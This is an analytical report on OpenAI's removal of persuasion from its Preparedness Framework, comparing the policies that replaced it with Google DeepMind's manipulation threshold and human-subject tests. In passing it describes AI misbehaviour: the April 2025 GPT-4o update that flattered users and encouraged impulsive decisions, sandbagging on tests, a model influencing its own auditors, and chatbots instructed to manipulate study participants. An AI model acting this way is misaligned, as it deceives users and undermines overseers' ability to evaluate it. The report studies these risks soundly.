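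OpenAI rated o1 Medium mainly on how persuasive people thought its messages were. Chen and colleagues criticised this because perceived persuasiveness is rarely correlated with actual changes of attitude. They noted that Anthropic had measured people's support for a claim before and after they read an argument, though they had other doubts about that experiment. So Anthropic was already using a better method when OpenAI wrote in February 2025 that its tests were missing the real risk.

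The time testing takes is a more serious obstacle. The four experiments in the 2026 study ran from October 2025 to May 2026, and a developer that releases a new model every few weeks can't wait seven months for each result. Testers can get results faster by using a model in place of the voter, as *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) does. In that test, a model tries over several rounds to move the voting choice of another model, always o4-mini, in a randomly chosen direction. Nearly all the models succeeded more than half the time, and the more capable ones tended to do better. Like OpenAI's MakeMePay, this test is useful for comparing models but shows little about how people would respond.

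The framework's routine for its Tracked Categories offers a way around this problem. It uses quick automated tests, with occasional slower studies to check them. Persuasion could be tested the same way, with a model playing the voter in routine tests and an experiment on real people once or twice a year.

A persuasion score tracks harm less well. It measures what happens once a conversation starts, but not whether anyone can start enough conversations to matter. It also doesn't distinguish harmful persuasion from ordinary persuasion. Someone who changes their mind after hearing accurate facts has not been harmed, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that persuasive AI could leave citizens better informed or help small charities compete with rich ones.

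These are real limits, but OpenAI accepts similar ones in the categories it kept. OpenAI tracks a model's ability to find security flaws, even though that ability is as useful for defending a network as for attacking it. A biology test measures the knowledge needed to make a pathogen, but not whether anyone with that knowledge intends to use it. If partial measurement disqualified a risk, it would seem to disqualify all the Tracked Categories.

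### Whether the danger is new

OpenAI's criterion also covers scale, cost and who the attacker is, so persuasion doesn't fail it just because propaganda is much older than AI, or because a rich government could have hired thousands of people to argue with strangers online in 2021. Hackenburg's team paid canvassers £140 an hour, which comes to about £33 of the canvasser's time for a typical 14-minute conversation. A small group could not afford many of those, and nobody could hire a million champion debaters at any price. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments of the 2026 study did better than the AI average once the researchers allowed for chance.

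The savings are smaller when a campaign also has to pay for attention. Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter costs between $48 and $74 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional methods. Campaigns would also find the traditional methods much easier to scale up. AI therefore seems to make an existing danger cheaper rather than create a new one, at least for campaigns that already have money.

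A stronger argument for OpenAI, which the company did not make, is that persuasion may depend less on frontier models than the other risks do. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model trained with ten times as much computing power would be only 1.6 points more persuasive, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. They also raised the effect of a small open model with eight billion parameters from about 6 points to 9 by adding a system that picked the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies. This made it as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

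If a propagandist can do this on a modest budget, a rule that keeps OpenAI's best model off the market gives less protection than a similar rule would for biology. This doesn't mean that persuasion fails the criterion, because the criterion compares against the tools of 2021, when small chatbots of this quality did not exist. But the weaker protection would have been a sensible reason to move persuasion to a policy that does not depend on holding back a model.

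### How long the effects last

OpenAI has a better case on the last criterion, because persuasion usually wears off. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Chen and colleagues found that a little over half of their chatbot's effect remained after five weeks, and about the same for the teacher's video.

The decline is steep over longer periods. In September 2026, Hackenburg's team followed up with participants in the expert study, most of them about ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, nor was any effect on charitable giving when participants got another £1 to donate or keep.

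These were single conversations, or a few on different subjects. People may talk to a chatbot every day, and nobody knows yet whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect. The influence operations that worried OpenAI in February 2025 relied on this kind of repetition.

A brief change in belief can also have lasting consequences. Someone who wants to change an election only needs voters to hold an opinion until they vote, and the winner then governs for years. A victim of fraud may realise the mistake the next morning, after the money has gone.

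Other remedies are also less dependable than they seem. Telling people that they were talking to an AI did not make the chatbot less persuasive in Chen and colleagues' first experiment. People in the 2026 study did not notice when a persuader gave them false information, and the share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they felt lied to.

People normally correct a bad decision by arguing about it, but a model that could convince almost anybody of anything could also convince them that there was nothing to correct. No current model comes close to this in experiments, and OpenAI could reasonably say that most of the harm from existing models is slow, limited and open to correction. The strongest evidence for that came more than a year after OpenAI removed the persuasion category.

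### Deaths, dollars and elections

Persuasion can lead to severe harm as OpenAI defines it. Someone could use a model to talk people out of taking a vaccine during an epidemic, or to stir up violence between ethnic groups. If scammers used a model to take $2,000 from each of 100 million people, the loss would be $200 billion. Fraud on that scale would be extraordinary, and no experiment suggests that a model could make it possible today. But the criterion requires only a plausible threat model, and the old Critical level described a model that could get almost anyone to act against their natural interest. It is easy to imagine such a model causing thousands of deaths.

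Damage to elections is different because OpenAI's definition of severe harm doesn't include it. Suppose investigators proved that a foreign government had used a chatbot to change the votes of half a million people, and that this had decided a presidential election. Under the framework, the interference would be a severe harm only if someone could show that the winner had caused thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage that the other candidate would not have caused.

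Even if researchers showed that models are ten times as persuasive as people, that the effects last for years and that millions of voters are talking to them, the damage to democracy would still not count under OpenAI's criteria. Experiments can show whether persuasion is measurable, but whether its harm can be put in deaths or dollars depends mostly on what OpenAI decided to count.

Counting deaths and dollars lets a company compare a pathogen with a cyberattack and decide where to put its staff. It also means an AI company doesn't have to call an election result harmful, which would seem like taking sides. But OpenAI could have avoided that problem by judging the method instead of the result, for example by treating covert deception of a set number of voters as severe, whoever won.

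The definition alone can't explain the removal, because it had hardly changed since the beta framework, which included persuasion. OpenAI must have started applying it more strictly in April 2025.

OpenAI did not apply the severity criterion as strictly to cybersecurity. The framework says a model with High cyber capability would remove bottlenecks that limit attackers, which could upset the balance between attack and defence by "scaling the volume of existing cyberattacks". It gives no estimate of deaths or losses. Almost the same description could apply to persuasion, since a limited supply of human workers has also constrained scammers and propagandists. But a cyberattack on a hospital or a power grid has an obvious route to death and financial loss, while most persuasion can cause such harm only by influencing people's decisions.

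### The same criteria applied to AI self-improvement

AI self-improvement, which OpenAI kept as a Tracked Category, is a harder comparison. OpenAI justified keeping it by calling it a "distinct plausible, net new, and potentially irremediable risk". That covers three of the five criteria, and the explanation is weakest on the other two.

On severity, OpenAI wrote that a rapid acceleration in AI could have "hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences". Roughly, AI speeds up AI research, new abilities appear faster than staff can test for them, and people may lose control of the systems. OpenAI describes no deaths in these steps. The deaths or losses would come later, in ways the company says are hard to predict.

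The acceleration is also hard to measure, and OpenAI itself called it "hard-to-track". A model reaches High when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. To apply this, someone has to estimate how much more OpenAI's staff are getting done and how much of that is due to the model. One of the two signs of a Critical model is that it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months, so OpenAI could confirm it only after it had been happening for a while. An experiment that records how many people changed their minds looks quite precise by comparison.

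OpenAI could fairly reply to some of this that losing control of AI could be far worse than a stolen election, and that faster AI progress would make every other risk in the framework harder to manage. A company might sensibly accept weaker evidence for a danger of that size. But this argument rests on the worst case, and OpenAI itself described persuasion's worst case as very bad. Persuasion could also weaken oversight. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that a model with goals of its own might influence the people who audit it.

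The comparison also shows that tracking a risk does not have to be very restrictive. At High, the only safeguard OpenAI lists specifically for self-improvement is tighter security against theft of the model, while for biology it lists safeguards against misuse. It could have kept persuasion as a Tracked Category on terms similar to those for self-improvement, testing each model and publishing the result, and left the difficult question of refusals for later.

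### Why persuasion is not a Research Category

Even if persuasion fails one of the five criteria, that doesn't explain why OpenAI left it out of the Research Categories, which are for areas that do not meet the criteria but still have the potential to "cause or contribute to severe harm".

The word "contribute" makes this criterion easy to meet. Sandbagging, when a model performs differently on a test than in real use, hurts nobody directly, but OpenAI made it a Research Category because it could hide other dangers. Persuasion contributes to severe harm in a more familiar way. Many cyberattacks start with an email that tricks someone into giving up a password, and terrorist groups have to persuade people to join.

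One possible answer is that OpenAI had already covered these uses under other headings, such as long-range autonomy, leaving only mass persuasion. Removing it would be reasonable if it had no plausible route to severe harm. The vaccine and fraud examples suggest that it has one, even if the route is long.

OpenAI also gave itself some discretion, writing that when a capability presents a real risk of severe harm, it "may decide to monitor it" as a Tracked Category or a Research Category. A risk could therefore meet the criteria and still be left out because the company had other priorities. But OpenAI did not say it lacked staff or time, and its promise to keep studying persuasion already covers most of the work a Research Category involves.

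For persuasion, the new status would mainly have added two modest duties, regular reviews by the Safety Advisory Group and public summaries where feasible. OpenAI may have thought that persuasion could not cause or contribute to severe harm at any level of ability, which would be a large change from its 2023 view, or it may not have wanted the duties. It has not published the analysis that would show which explanation is right.

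### Where the removal rests

The severity criterion best explains the removal. The evidence now supports a plausible path from persuasive models to large effects on opinion, researchers can measure the central step, and the low cost of a skilled persuader is new. Persuasive effects also fade, which gives OpenAI some extra support, though much less when the aim is to win a vote or take someone's money.

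The argument that persuasion is not severe enough to track is fairly strong for models that persuade about as well as those in the 2025 and 2026 experiments. A shift of 13 points that mostly disappears within a year, among people who agreed to a conversation, is far less severe than thousands of deaths. The argument is weak for a model at the old High or Critical level, because OpenAI's own description of those levels implied national consequences. A framework is supposed to prepare for models that do not exist yet, so the second case matters more.

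OpenAI also wrote this definition. As long as it stands, evidence about elections alone can't bring persuasion back into the framework, however strong. OpenAI could change the definition in the rewrite that Constantin reported in August 2026. Until it does, protecting elections from its models depends on the policies it moved the risk to.

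## What do the policies that took over persuasion require, and are they enforced?

People disagreed from the start about whether ordinary company rules could replace the framework's safeguards on persuasion. In April 2025, an AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI told Fortune that it seemed reasonable to address malicious persuasion through the terms of service, partly because the risk is hard to evaluate before release. Oren Etzioni, the founder of TrueMedia, which offers tools for fighting AI-manipulated content, called the change a mistake because language models are becoming more persuasive.

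All three policies that OpenAI named already existed while persuasion was in the framework. The February 2025 Model Spec banned targeted political manipulation, a rule listed in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. OpenAI had restricted political campaigning since at least 2023 and had reported on influence operations since 2024. So in April 2025 the company removed one layer of protection and left the others unchanged. The remaining policies could make up for the loss only if OpenAI strengthened them afterwards.

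### A narrower ban on political campaigning

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), which took effect on 29 October, banned uses ranging from harassment to weapons development. The company reserved the right to withhold access from anyone who broke the rules, and customers could appeal if they thought it had made a mistake.

The political rule was broad at that point. OpenAI's Model Spec, published two days earlier, described the policies as prohibiting political campaigning and lobbying, including producing political messages at scale.

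By May 2026, OpenAI was describing a narrower ban. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI to step up cyber defenses, anti-misinformation efforts ahead of global elections* (2026), the company prohibited people from using its products to create or distribute "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Campaigns could use them for work directed by a person, such as planning, internal briefings, translation and everyday writing. OpenAI may have seen this as a clarification, but a campaign that took the 2025 description literally, seven months earlier, would have had to avoid ChatGPT altogether.

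The new wording has a practical advantage because OpenAI can see volume in its own records. An account that generates 50,000 slightly different appeals to voters stands out, while a campaign manager asking for help with a speech looks much like any other user. But users can spread the volume over many accounts, and a few very good messages can reach millions of people through other channels.

OpenAI's plan for the 2026 US midterm elections prohibited election interference, deceptive campaigning and efforts to discourage people from voting, according to Campaigns & Elections' *OpenAI Outlines Election Safeguards Ahead of Midterms*. Bernard (2026) reports in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* that the plan came two months after Senator Mark Warner wrote to technology companies recommending measures against deceptive election content.

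OpenAI also said its new advertising business would not run political ads, but the promise covers only this election cycle. It is useful because a persuader's main difficulty is finding people willing to listen, and ChatGPT has a very large audience. The old framework did not address access to audiences.

The latest version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) takes effect on 20 November. The main reported change is that companies will need approval before reselling direct access to OpenAI's models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). This should make it harder for a propagandist to hide behind a reseller. A consultant who builds a political chatbot into their own app would not need approval for that alone, but the other rules would still apply.

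### Campaigns that used ChatGPT anyway

Reporters had found gaps in the enforcement of the political rules long before April 2025. In March 2023, OpenAI banned campaign material aimed at particular demographic groups. That August, ChatGPT still wrote messages for The Washington Post urging suburban women in their forties to vote for Donald Trump and young city dwellers to vote for Joe Biden. OpenAI did act in some conspicuous cases. In January 2024, it suspended the developer behind a chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips, then a Democratic presidential candidate.

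The evidence from 2026 is also mixed. According to *Yapay zekâ seçim kampanyalarının içinde*, an article in the Turkish business newspaper Ekonomim, 39 candidates for Congress reported paying for OpenAI subscriptions during this election cycle. Two reported using them to prepare advertisements, which OpenAI's policy forbids. About 30 political parties and action committees had also paid the company.

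Most of this spending probably didn't break the rule. The candidate who spent the most had paid about $3,260 since 2025, and the Republican National Committee had paid about $9,700, amounts that would cover ordinary office subscriptions. The two candidates who reported making advertisements did so in public filings, so they either didn't know about the rule or didn't expect OpenAI to enforce it. Political consultants told reporters that the filings understate how many campaigns use AI.

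ChatGPT responded inconsistently to requests for campaign messages. In late July and early August, it wrote fundraising messages aimed at mothers on behalf of a female veteran running for office, but later refused the same request. In other tests, it wrote a fundraising email for a candidate and refused an identical request the same day.

The change between summer and the later attempt could mean that OpenAI, which said in May that its detection systems had improved since 2024, tightened its enforcement. The same-day results are harder to explain that way. If a model refuses only some of the time, anyone who wants the email can ask again. Inconsistent refusals also hurt honest campaigns, because whether a candidate gets help depends partly on luck.

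One fundraising email does very little harm, and OpenAI could fairly prefer to spend its investigators' time on foreign governments. But these cases are the easiest to catch, because the user names the candidate and the purpose. A persuader who left out both would be much more likely to avoid detection.

### What the Model Spec lets a persuader do

The Model Spec's main rule on political persuasion is one of its hard limits, which OpenAI calls root-level rules. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI forbids its models to help with content designed to manipulate the political views of specific people or demographic groups. Its examples are a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, and social media posts that use the economic worries of young British adults to stir up anger at the government.

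OpenAI allows persuasion for a general audience. It wants the model to write a persuasive speech in favour of a candidate if a user asks for one, and to respond when someone asks it to change their mind about taxes. If a user describes himself as a 41-year-old father and asks to be talked out of voting for a candidate, the model should offer relevant information and general arguments for the other side, without tailoring the persuasion to him. OpenAI's reason is that a manipulator could otherwise get round the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to influence.

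OpenAI explains the rule partly as caution while its models' persuasive abilities advance. But the rule restricts tailoring, which is one of the weaker techniques, judging by 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues in which facts mattered more. The Spec still lets a model give a general audience any number of facts, so the rule protects against mass persuasion less than it appears to. Banning appeals to somebody's insecurities is still justified, because they would be objectionable even if they rarely worked.

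Other rules are defaults. OpenAI wants its models to take an objective point of view unless someone, such as a developer (a customer who builds software on the models), instructs them otherwise. In one example in the Spec, a developer has told a chatbot to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction, and says that some forms of deliberate deception would break the usage policies.

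An organisation could therefore build a chatbot that argues one side of a political question with everyone who visits its website, without tailoring its arguments to anybody. The researchers did something quite close to this in their experiments. The Spec would permit it, so stopping it would depend on the usage policies. As OpenAI described those policies in May 2026, the ban on scaled messaging covers candidates, parties and ballot measures. It is unclear whether the policies also prohibit a campaign on some other issue, although the older ban on lobbying might apply.

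The two policies also fit together awkwardly. OpenAI tells its models to generally assume good intentions, and never to ask users about their intent just to decide whether to refuse. This is reasonable for ordinary people, most of whom have harmless reasons for their requests, but it means that a model writing a speech for a candidate usually can't tell whether it is helping a student or a campaign. OpenAI acknowledges this problem for spam and scams, which it says are difficult to address through model behaviour because they depend on how someone uses the text afterwards. It relies on monitoring and other measures outside the model to address them.

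The Spec covers one danger that the framework hardly touched, manipulation by the AI company itself. OpenAI forbids its models to steer users towards an agenda of their own, whether through psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts or selective emphasis. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* also points to OpenAI's commitments not to use hidden instructions to compromise ChatGPT's objectivity and not to optimise responses for revenue. Such promises are hard for outsiders to check, but they are valuable in a product that so many people consult about politics.

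### The reorganisation of October 2026

OpenAI rearranged the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. CNA reported that honesty and transparency includes being open about what a model does not know, and that human agency includes helping users make their own decisions. Both values are relevant to manipulation, since a manipulator tries to make somebody's decision for them.

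The changes to the rules seem modest. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI presented the values as principles already in the document. It removed most of its detailed guidance on style but kept the rule on objectivity. Users and developers can still ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one just because it guesses the user would like to hear it.

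In a new political example, a user who once said "I'm a committed Democrat" asks for news about a Supreme Court decision. The model should explain how both supporters and critics see the decision, without quietly slanting its account towards the user's party. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz worried about what it implied that OpenAI had to warn against this. He judged the new document similar to the old one overall, and found no change in the red-line principles, which are OpenAI's highest-level commitments. They include a promise not to let anyone use its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation.

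He also noticed that OpenAI had lowered the rule on controlling the side effects of a model's actions from root level to user level, so users can now explicitly override it. This change is unrelated to persuasion and may make little practical difference, but it shows that OpenAI can turn one of its strictest limits into a default during an ordinary revision. Like that rule, the rule on political manipulation has no particular legal status.

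In other respects, outsiders can follow changes to the Spec more easily than they could follow changes to the framework, because OpenAI publishes successive versions and a change log. But OpenAI said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) that it would stop writing a blog post about every update, so readers have to look for the changes themselves. Any OpenAI employee can propose an edit, and staff from several departments approve the final text.

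In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave. They largely agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI made some changes to it where they disagreed. Nobody ran a comparable survey on whether persuasion should stay in the Preparedness Framework.

### Whether models follow the Spec

OpenAI began measuring compliance before it moved persuasion out of its safety framework. In February 2025, it described a set of difficult prompts, written by models and reviewed by experts, for testing whether its models followed each principle. OpenAI reported "significant improvements" over its best system of May 2024 and attributed most of them to better training. Some of the difference may have come from changes to the rules.

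In March 2026, OpenAI published Model Spec Evals, a broader set of tests designed to cover as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible with a few examples each. It reported broad improvement over successive models, and again acknowledged that judging older models against newer rules may have had a small effect.

A wide, shallow set of tests like this is good for finding rules that a model has failed to learn. It is less useful for measuring how well a rule holds up against someone determined to break it, who will try many wordings and keep the one that works. The inconsistent fundraising emails show why this limitation matters.

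OpenAI acknowledged again in October 2026 that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. One reason is that training lags behind the text. OpenAI wrote that training can also accidentally teach a model the wrong behaviour, which it treats as a serious bug. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and then behave badly in a new situation.

Even perfect compliance with the policies would not replace the old persuasion tests, which were meant to measure how convincing a model's writing was. A model could follow every rule in the Spec while its general political speeches became steadily more persuasive.

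### What OpenAI's investigators find

Of the three policies, only misuse investigations directly look for people trying to manipulate the public. OpenAI's August report *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how the company banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that originated in Russia. The accounts promoted the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an expert community based in Israel.

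Investigators started with AI-generated social media posts and found a much larger operation behind them. Its website contained copied academic work under the wrong names and a "sovereignty" index that made Russia look good. The operators had tried to hide their location. Although the campaign was elaborate, OpenAI concluded that it appeared to have reached relatively small audiences.

Covert campaigns are often found to have small audiences. In May 2024, OpenAI described five such campaigns and placed none of them above the second step on a six-step scale of impact. In October 2025, it said it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, including some involved in scams and cyberattacks.

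These results partly support OpenAI's decision. If influence operations struggle to find an audience, a more persuasive model may not help them much, and investigators may be better placed than testers to deal with them. Much of the activity in the Russian case also took place outside ChatGPT, where no test of a model would have found it.

However, OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, and it is less likely to catch one that uses its models well, with many unconnected accounts and no obvious slogans. Impact is also harder to judge for private conversations than for public posts, which have visible views and replies. Conversations may deserve more attention, since GPT-4o was considerably more persuasive in them than in written messages in the experiments on AI persuasion.

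OpenAI defines influence operations as deceptive attempts to sway public opinion or political outcomes by people who hide their identity or intentions. OpenAI therefore already judges covert manipulation by its method, regardless of election results or the number of deaths, and the framework's severity criterion could have done the same.

The definition leaves out persuaders who don't hide their identity. A political party or a wealthy individual could use a model to hold millions of conversations under their own name, and investigators would have to rely on the campaigning rules to stop them.

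### The flattering update to GPT-4o

A written rule can fail when no test checks whether the model follows it, as an OpenAI update showed ten days after the company removed persuasion from the framework. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a change to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

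The Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy. OpenAI explained in a post on 2 May that one change in the update was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like agreement, and this signal weakened the main one that had kept flattery in check. The update did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

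The old framework would probably not have caught this either. None of its three persuasion tests measured flattery, and a Medium rating would have let the update through. But the episode involved influence that builds up through a relationship, which OpenAI had worried about in its February review. The company found the problem only after people had been using the update for several days.

OpenAI promised to change how it reviews launches. It said it would treat behaviour problems, including deception and personality, as "blocking concerns", and would hold back a launch because of imperfect measurements or testers' impressions even when user trials looked good. It also promised better tests for sycophancy and an early testing stage for some models, open to volunteers.

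On paper, this is a fairly demanding release gate. It is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's treatment of persuasion a few weeks earlier, when it expressed doubts about its own tests shortly before it stopped requiring any. If rough measures and testers' impressions are enough to stop a launch over flattery, they could also have been enough to stop one over persuasion.

### Emotional reliance and a partial gate

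OpenAI went further in October 2025 with emotional reliance, its term for an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT that displaces other relationships. It estimated that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users showed signs of heightened attachment. It claimed more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so this would be over a million people. It warned that such conversations are rare and difficult to measure.

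On 27 October, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to the baseline safety tests it runs on future models. It reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended 97% of the time on a set of deliberately difficult conversations, compared with 50% for the previous version. The same day, it added a root-level rule to the Model Spec that forbids relationships that undermine a user's capacity or desire for contact with other people. For example, if a user says they feel like giving up on their friends, the model should not suggest relying on it instead. In November, OpenAI included emotional reliance results in the system card for its next model, GPT-5.1.

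The lighter policies became stricter in one area, emotional reliance, which now has a written rule that nobody can override, a test for new models and published results. OpenAI did not announce a score that would stop a release, although its promise from May could be grounds for stopping one. The announcement also left out the Safety Advisory Group and the board, which both had a role in decisions about a model's risk level under the framework.

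The new protections mostly concern what a model does to the person using it, such as sycophancy and encouraging emotional reliance. ChatGPT's users can complain about these problems or leave. The framework's persuasion category was largely about what someone could use a model to do to other people, such as voters targeted by a campaign or victims of a scam. Those people may never learn that OpenAI's model was involved, and the policies OpenAI named still include no equivalent test or gate to protect them. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, is a separate commitment.

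### The old and new protections compared

| | Beta framework | Usage policies | Model Spec | Misuse investigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release test | Persuasion tests before, during and after training | None | Compliance tests; since October 2025, tests of emotional reliance as well | None |
| Stated threshold | Four levels of persuasive ability | None for ability; some uses are banned | None for ability; some requests are banned | None for ability; covert deception triggers action |
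| Release gate | No release above Medium after safeguards | None for models; resellers need approval from November 2026 | None in the text; a separate promise of May 2025 covers behaviour problems | None |
| Who decides | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse it | OpenAI staff, with an appeal for customers | Staff from several departments approve the rules | OpenAI's investigators |
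| What is published | In practice, a rating and test results for major models | The rules | The rules, a change log, test prompts and some results | Selected cases, after the event |
| How the text can be changed | A written case with evidence for and against, visible to the board | OpenAI issues a new version with a start date | Any employee can propose a change; OpenAI publishes new versions | No comparable text; OpenAI chooses what to pursue |

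The policies in the three right-hand columns cover much that the framework did not. They apply to ordinary manipulation, while the framework let OpenAI release any model rated Medium, however many small frauds or dishonest campaigns it might assist. They also apply to old and cheap models, which a propagandist may prefer. Investigators see what people do, including the false names and fake websites they use with a model's output, and can ban someone the same day. A company with only the framework would be poorly protected against most current manipulation.

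The framework included a check of how persuasive a new model was before its release. None of the three policies that took over persuasion includes that check for political persuasion or fraud. OpenAI strengthened its protections for ChatGPT's own users after April 2025, but its description of the campaigning ban became narrower, and the hard limit in the Spec still covers only targeted messages. A future model could write general political arguments far more convincing than today's without breaking a rule in any of the three policies, and academics testing it after release might be the first to measure the difference.

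## Where do other AI developers put manipulation risk?

Five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, Google DeepMind added much the same risk to its own under the name "harmful manipulation". This was a new commitment for Google. The first version of its framework, from May 2024, covered areas such as autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, a summary in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents.

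### Google's manipulation threshold

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) includes manipulation among its capability thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels. A model reaches the manipulation level if its conversations can "systematically and substantially change" what people believe and do in high-stakes situations that Google has identified, and if this could reasonably lead to extra harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. This is easier to test than OpenAI's old "country-wide change agent" threshold because it describes an effect on the people who talk to the model, but Google gives no number for "substantially" or "severe".

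Google gave only brief reasons for adding the level. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the addition built on Google's research into how generative AI manipulates people, and that the company would keep working on how to measure the risk. This does more to explain why Google felt able to add the level than why the danger is severe. A Google DeepMind representative similarly told Axios (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025) that the company was tracking the capability and had developed new tests, some with human participants.

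Two months later, Google gave more detail about severity in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), listing economic, physical and psychological harms, and harms to society such as "democratic degradation". OpenAI's definition of severe harm covers only deaths, grave injuries and economic losses. A manipulated election could count as a harm in its own right under Google's list, but Google has not said how much damage to a democracy would be severe.

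Before releasing a model that reaches the level, Google must build and test safeguards and write a safety case, a checkable argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. An internal governance body must accept the safety case before anyone outside the company gets the model, except in low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. Google may continue to develop the model in the meantime. It may also consider whether another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards.

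Google recommends only moderate security against theft for a model that reaches its manipulation threshold, arguing that manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and that society can defend itself. OpenAI could have made a similar argument under its criterion that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable. Google used the argument to limit one costly safeguard, but kept its manipulation tests and deployment gate.

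Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) did not change the definition of the manipulation level. It raised the recommended security for manipulation, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from level 2 to "2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Google still labels the manipulation level "exploratory" and warns that it may change substantially. Despite this label, the release conditions for manipulation are not optional. The 2025 version attached them to manipulation, though not to its exploratory levels for misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend).

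Version 3.1 also introduced lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. Google set them for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and for misalignment, but not for manipulation. This is a pity, because a lower threshold would probably be the relevant one for current models, which can clearly shift opinions but are far from causing a national disaster. The outside review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considered the update an improvement overall, but called its new governance section thin and noted that Google still relied on its own judgement with limited external accountability.

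### How Google tests for manipulation

To test Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, Google recruited 610 people in the UK through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Of these, 421 talked to a chatbot instructed to win them over to a particular position and given a set of manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments for or against the position. Everyone rated their opinion before and after, and Google checked whether they were willing to sign a petition or donate to a related cause.

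Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, both beat the flashcards on most measures. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often but was not significantly more effective. Google concluded that the results did not come near its alert threshold, an early warning set a little below the critical level. It did not say what result would have come near, so readers cannot tell how much more persuasive a model would have to be before Google acted. A study of this size could also miss a modest improvement from one model to the next.

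Google also had outside testers send the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as radicalisation and harm to democracy. They found a low rate of overtly harmful responses. The test did not measure whether anyone would believe what the model wrote.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to nine studies with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. A third of the participants read one-sided flashcards. The others talked for at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal. In one version, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, and in the other they told it not to deceive anyone or make anything up.

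| Subject | What participants decided | What they could do about it | How the chatbot compared with flashcards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | How far they supported a policy | Sign a petition, or give part of a bonus to a campaign group | It shifted more opinions and got more signatures, but not significantly more donations |
| Finance | How to split a sum between a safe fund and a risky one | Ask to see an adviser, or stake a real bonus on their choice | It shifted more choices and got more people to stake the bonus, but not to see an adviser |
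| Health | Which of two food supplements they preferred | Ask to see an adviser, or give up part of a bonus for a trial | The manipulative version reversed more preferences; neither version significantly changed what people did |

In the health studies, Gemini without manipulative instructions strengthened people's existing preferences less than the flashcards did. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safety training on health may have made its conversation duller, and participants rated it as more repetitive in those studies. The flashcards were also unusually persuasive on health, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews from focus groups.

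In the policy studies, another model, acting as a judge, found manipulative tactics in 30.3% of Gemini's responses when Gemini was instructed to use them and in 8.8% when it was not. Surprisingly, the two versions were still about equally successful on most measures. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, and maligning other people with more, but these are only correlations.

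This is awkward for a category built around manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as influence that gets around a person's ability to reason, unlike rational persuasion, which offers facts and sound arguments. They can count manipulative tactics and changed minds, but they cannot yet show that the tactics changed the minds, so they call their measure of success "persuasive efficacy". Someone who moved money into the risky fund may have been tricked or persuaded by a good argument.

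The tests also leave out much of what OpenAI used to include under persuasion, such as articles or posts that a propagandist might generate and spread. They cover only text conversations in which the model itself does the manipulating. The funds, supplements and campaign groups were fictitious and the bonuses were worth a few pounds at most, because no ethics committee would let researchers cause real harm. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, cautioned that behaviour in these studies does not necessarily predict behaviour outside them, and said that Google planned to look at audio, video and models that act on their own.

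### What can be tested before release

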